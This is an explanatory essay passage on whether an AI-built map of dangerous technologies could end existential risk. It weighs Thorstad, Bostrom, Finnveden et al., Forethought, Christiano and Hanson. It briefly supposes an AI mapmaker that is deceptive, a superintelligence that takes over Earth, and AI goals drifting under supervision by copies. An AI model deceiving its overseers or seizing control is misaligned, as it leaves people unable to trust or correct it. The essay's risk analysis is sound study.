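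### Reasons to expect the danger to end

People who think this century is dangerous usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that this suggests later centuries will be even more dangerous, because their technology will be more powerful. He examines three reasons to think later centuries will be safer.

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its inventions, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks neither explains how these changes would reduce the risk by so much. He estimates that a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population. Its reasons to prevent extinction might therefore be twenty times as strong, but the time of perils view requires a much larger change.

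Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) offers an economic argument. In his model, the risk at any time is proportional to

Cᵋ ÷ Hᵝ,

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils view, but objects that the worst dangers come from new technology, not consumption. Governments may also spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. And safety technology can itself be dangerous. Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids, for example, because people might use it to steer one towards the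 Earth.

The third argument is that settling other planets would prevent one disaster from killing everyone. Ćirković, who proposed the technology map, has also argued that space settlement is the only viable route to long-term survival. It would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 for the next century, a tiny part of the one in six he estimates for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but people will not build those for millennia.

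Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage such risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. His doubts therefore don't refute the proposal to map dangerous technologies. A map would add some of the detail he finds missing from "wisdom" by specifying what people needed to know and what they should leave alone. People using it would still face cases like asteroid deflection, where it is risky both to build the technology and not to build it.

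### How low the risk would have to fall

If the yearly risk of extinction is r, the chance of surviving for t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year sounds small, but it makes surviving 10,000 years very unlikely:

| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

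Suppose that all the risk comes from black balls, that all are equally dangerous, and that people never build the ones they identify. A map that found 99 per cent of them would cut the risk a hundredfold, from the level in the first row of the table to the level in the second. That would raise the chance of surviving 10,000 years from about one in 20,000 to nine in ten.

Such foresight would not make humanity permanently safe. Cutting the yearly risk of extinction a hundredfold would let civilisation last a hundred times as long with the same chance of survival, but any constant yearly risk, however small, makes extinction nearly certain eventually. The risk would have to keep falling for the danger to end.

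### A list that ends and a list that grows

Whether the risk keeps falling depends partly on how many catastrophic technologies are possible. In the earlier example, a superintelligence that detected each of 20 black balls with 99 per cent probability had an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one. If people avoid everything it finds, their total risk from black balls is at most 18 per cent, however long they survive. Once they have built everything else they want, the remaining risk is close to zero.

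If a new catastrophic technology comes within reach every century and the map misses 1 per cent of them, the chance that it has missed none is 37 per cent after 10,000 years and 0.004 per cent after 100,000. The map would have lengthened the time of perils without ending it. Someone who thought a list of 20 technologies and a list that grows like this were equally likely would put the chance of surviving for a million years at about 41 per cent, almost all of it because the list might be finite.

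Civilisation could survive a growing list of dangerous technologies if the AI got better at identifying them quickly enough. If its chance of missing one started at 1 per cent per century and halved every century, the total chance of a miss would never exceed 2 per cent. Slower improvement would also help a lot. If the chance of a miss were 1 per cent in the first century, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, civilisation would still have about a 91 per cent chance of lasting a million years. It would eventually fail, but the risk would build up so slowly that few people would care.

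Nobody knows whether the list of catastrophic technologies is finite. If Deutsch is right that the laws of nature determine which technologies are possible, learning more would not make new ones possible. But there are so many possible devices that people might never finish listing them. It would be better to count kinds of danger than individual devices, since one bounding argument could cover thousands of them. If most dangers fell into a few classes, the list could be finite in practice even as the number of inventions kept growing.

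However, a list of inventions would leave out dangers that depend on scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of nuclear fusion. A single fusion reactor would not be a black ball, but if people used fusion to produce half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. The paper also warns that a much larger economy could build much larger nuclear arsenals, and that a country might go to war because it feared a rival was about to overtake it. Avoiding new weapons would not remove those risks.

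Even if the list were complete and finite, people would have to keep choosing not to build the technologies on it. Suppose the map correctly identifies all 20, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of being built anyway. Civilisation would have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. To raise that to 90 per cent, the yearly chance for each technology would have to fall to about one in two million. Foresight can limit the risk from dangers nobody noticed, but someone could still ignore a warning for as long as the technology is possible.

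### Keeping a warning for a million years

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested a way to make restraint last. He defines a "singleton" as a world with a single decision-making body and no rivals able to oppose it, and calls it "wise" if it is patient and pays close attention to existential risk. A wise singleton passes his sustainability threshold if its abilities would eventually let it settle and reshape a large part of the universe it could reach. Bostrom thinks this threshold is quite low, so a united and careful civilisation might not need much more technology to have a very long future.

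The singleton would have no rivals to strike first and no opponents plotting to destroy it, but accidents like the strangelet disaster would still be possible. Bostrom handles these by assuming that the singleton understands existential risks, so his argument assumes much of the foresight that a technology map is supposed to provide.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an institution could keep to its rules for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and an institution that no other power can challenge. The institution could store its rules, including a ban on certain weapons, in many places and use error-correcting codes to repair damaged copies. It could also keep the original version of the AI that interprets the rules and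 restart it whenever a new case came up. They claim only that people could build such an institution, not that they will.

Error correction would solve the problem of forgetting, which is serious for any ban meant to outlast every government so far. But it would also preserve mistakes. If the AI's first list of dangerous technologies left one out, every copy would too, and restarting the original AI would bring back its original blind spots. The institution would have to let the AI learn, which Finnveden and colleagues recognise might change its goals. They suggest having less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned more, although the less experienced copies might struggle to judge a danger that depended on new physics.

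They also think the institution might need the most advanced AI in existence, because a weaker system might not understand what a stronger one was doing. A mapmaker might need to be the most advanced system too, because it probably could not foresee the inventions of a more capable rival.

An institution that did not trust its predictions about which technologies are dangerous could limit the number of technologies ever built by stopping invention altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth if it accepted complete stagnation. But it might then lack the technology to leave before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. People could do better by stopping only once they had the technologies they most wanted. Slowing down would help less than it seems if the danger comes from each new invention, because a civilisation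 that invented half as fast would last twice as long but reach the same number of inventions.

In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called the possibility of such stability a weak point in his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later wrote one, and they are least certain about whether AI systems would keep the same goals. They also warn that an institution able to preserve good rules for millions of years could preserve terrible ones. A world that ended extinction risk this way might still suffer an existential catastrophe.

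### Would the map arrive in time?

A superintelligence that could identify dangerous technologies could also help people invent them. Nielsen worries that it would find threats much faster than people do, and this concern applies before anyone has a reliable map of those threats. If AI systems speed up research before they become trustworthy, the most dangerous years could come just before the map is ready.

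Forethought's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, the paper expects its contribution to grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends, compared with less than 5 per cent a year for total research effort now. It argues that the resulting burst of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years.

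"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the past century at ten times its actual speed. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that speed, Szilard would have had about 14 months between conceiving of the nuclear chain reaction and the first test, instead of nearly 12 years. The warning about mirror life would have come about a year before anyone was likely to build it, instead of at least a decade.

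Forethought's researchers expect the fastest progress where people can rely on reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. This might let people map dangerous technologies faster than they can be built, because much of the mapping would be reasoning and simulation, while many dangerous devices would need laboratories and factories. The advantage would be smaller for software, which people can develop almost as quickly as they can reason about it. Persuading governments to trust a map would also take time, because people and institutions would not speed up as much as research.

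The risk would depend heavily on how soon people trusted the map. Suppose that dangerous inventions normally bring a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and that AI makes them arrive ten times faster for a decade, raising the risk to 1 per cent a year. Without a map, the risk over the decade would be about 9.6 per cent. A map that was trusted from the start and cut the annual risk a hundredfold would reduce this to about 0.1 per cent. If people took five years to trust the same map, the total would be about 5 per cent, almost all of it from the years of waiting. Trusting the map immediately would avoid this delay but could be worse if the AI was wrong or deceptive and people relied on its verdicts to build something catastrophic.

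This trade-off would disappear if developers could delay risky research while others checked which technologies were dangerous. That would require agreement between companies and between countries, which an AI could not simply produce on request. Forethought's researchers think aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress creates, but not those that arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow-moving institutions, may be possible only if people start work beforehand.

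People can probably leave the task of identifying dangerous technologies to later AI, since they cannot do much of it themselves. It looks more urgent to decide who would hold the resulting map of technologies, who could check it, and what would happen when it showed a danger. Governments may find it easier to agree on these rules while nobody knows what the map will contain. Once it showed that a weapon would give one country an advantage, that country would have a reason to object to the rules.

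### Why coordination would still be necessary

In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the world will have to coordinate sooner or later and that learning to control AI only postpones this, although he still thought such control seemed very valuable. AI is one of many technologies that might be destructive, and if the world cannot coordinate to handle them, controlling AI only means that something else may destroy the world later.

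A map could make that coordination much easier. Governments would need to agree on a short list of technologies instead of preparing for every possible invention, and a superintelligence might also help them negotiate and check compliance. But they would still have to coordinate for as long as the listed technologies remained possible. Christiano's point is therefore a good objection to the idea that an aligned superintelligence would end the danger on its own, but a weaker objection to building one, because gaining time is worthwhile if people use it to reach those agreements.

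### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

All this assumes a growing danger that a map could reduce. The economist Robin Hanson questioned that assumption in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018). Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with things like guns, germs and hacking, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He also worried that reasoning from extreme but unlikely scenarios would lead to bad policy, since people can imagine such scenarios to support less governance as well as more.

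Two people have looked for a trend in how much harm individuals or small groups can do. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg plotted an index of weapon deadliness and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

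This is useful evidence against the idea that destructive power spreads steadily to individuals, but much weaker evidence against a black ball, which might appear without any trend leading up to it, as fire would on Nielsen's magnesium planet. The cost of making a weapon can also be misleading because, as one reader of Hanson's post pointed out, someone who steals a nuclear weapon does not pay to build it.

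If Hanson is right, people need a map less urgently. Suppose the yearly risk is only 0.00001 per cent. A hundredfold cut would raise the chance of surviving 10,000 years from 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and few people would give up much for that. Yet longtermists who count every future century equally would value the map far more than they would in a more dangerous world, because in Thorstad's model it would raise civilisation's expected lifespan from about ten million years to a billion. Even so, people could wait a thousand years before drawing it, with only a 0.01 per cent chance of disaster in the meantime.
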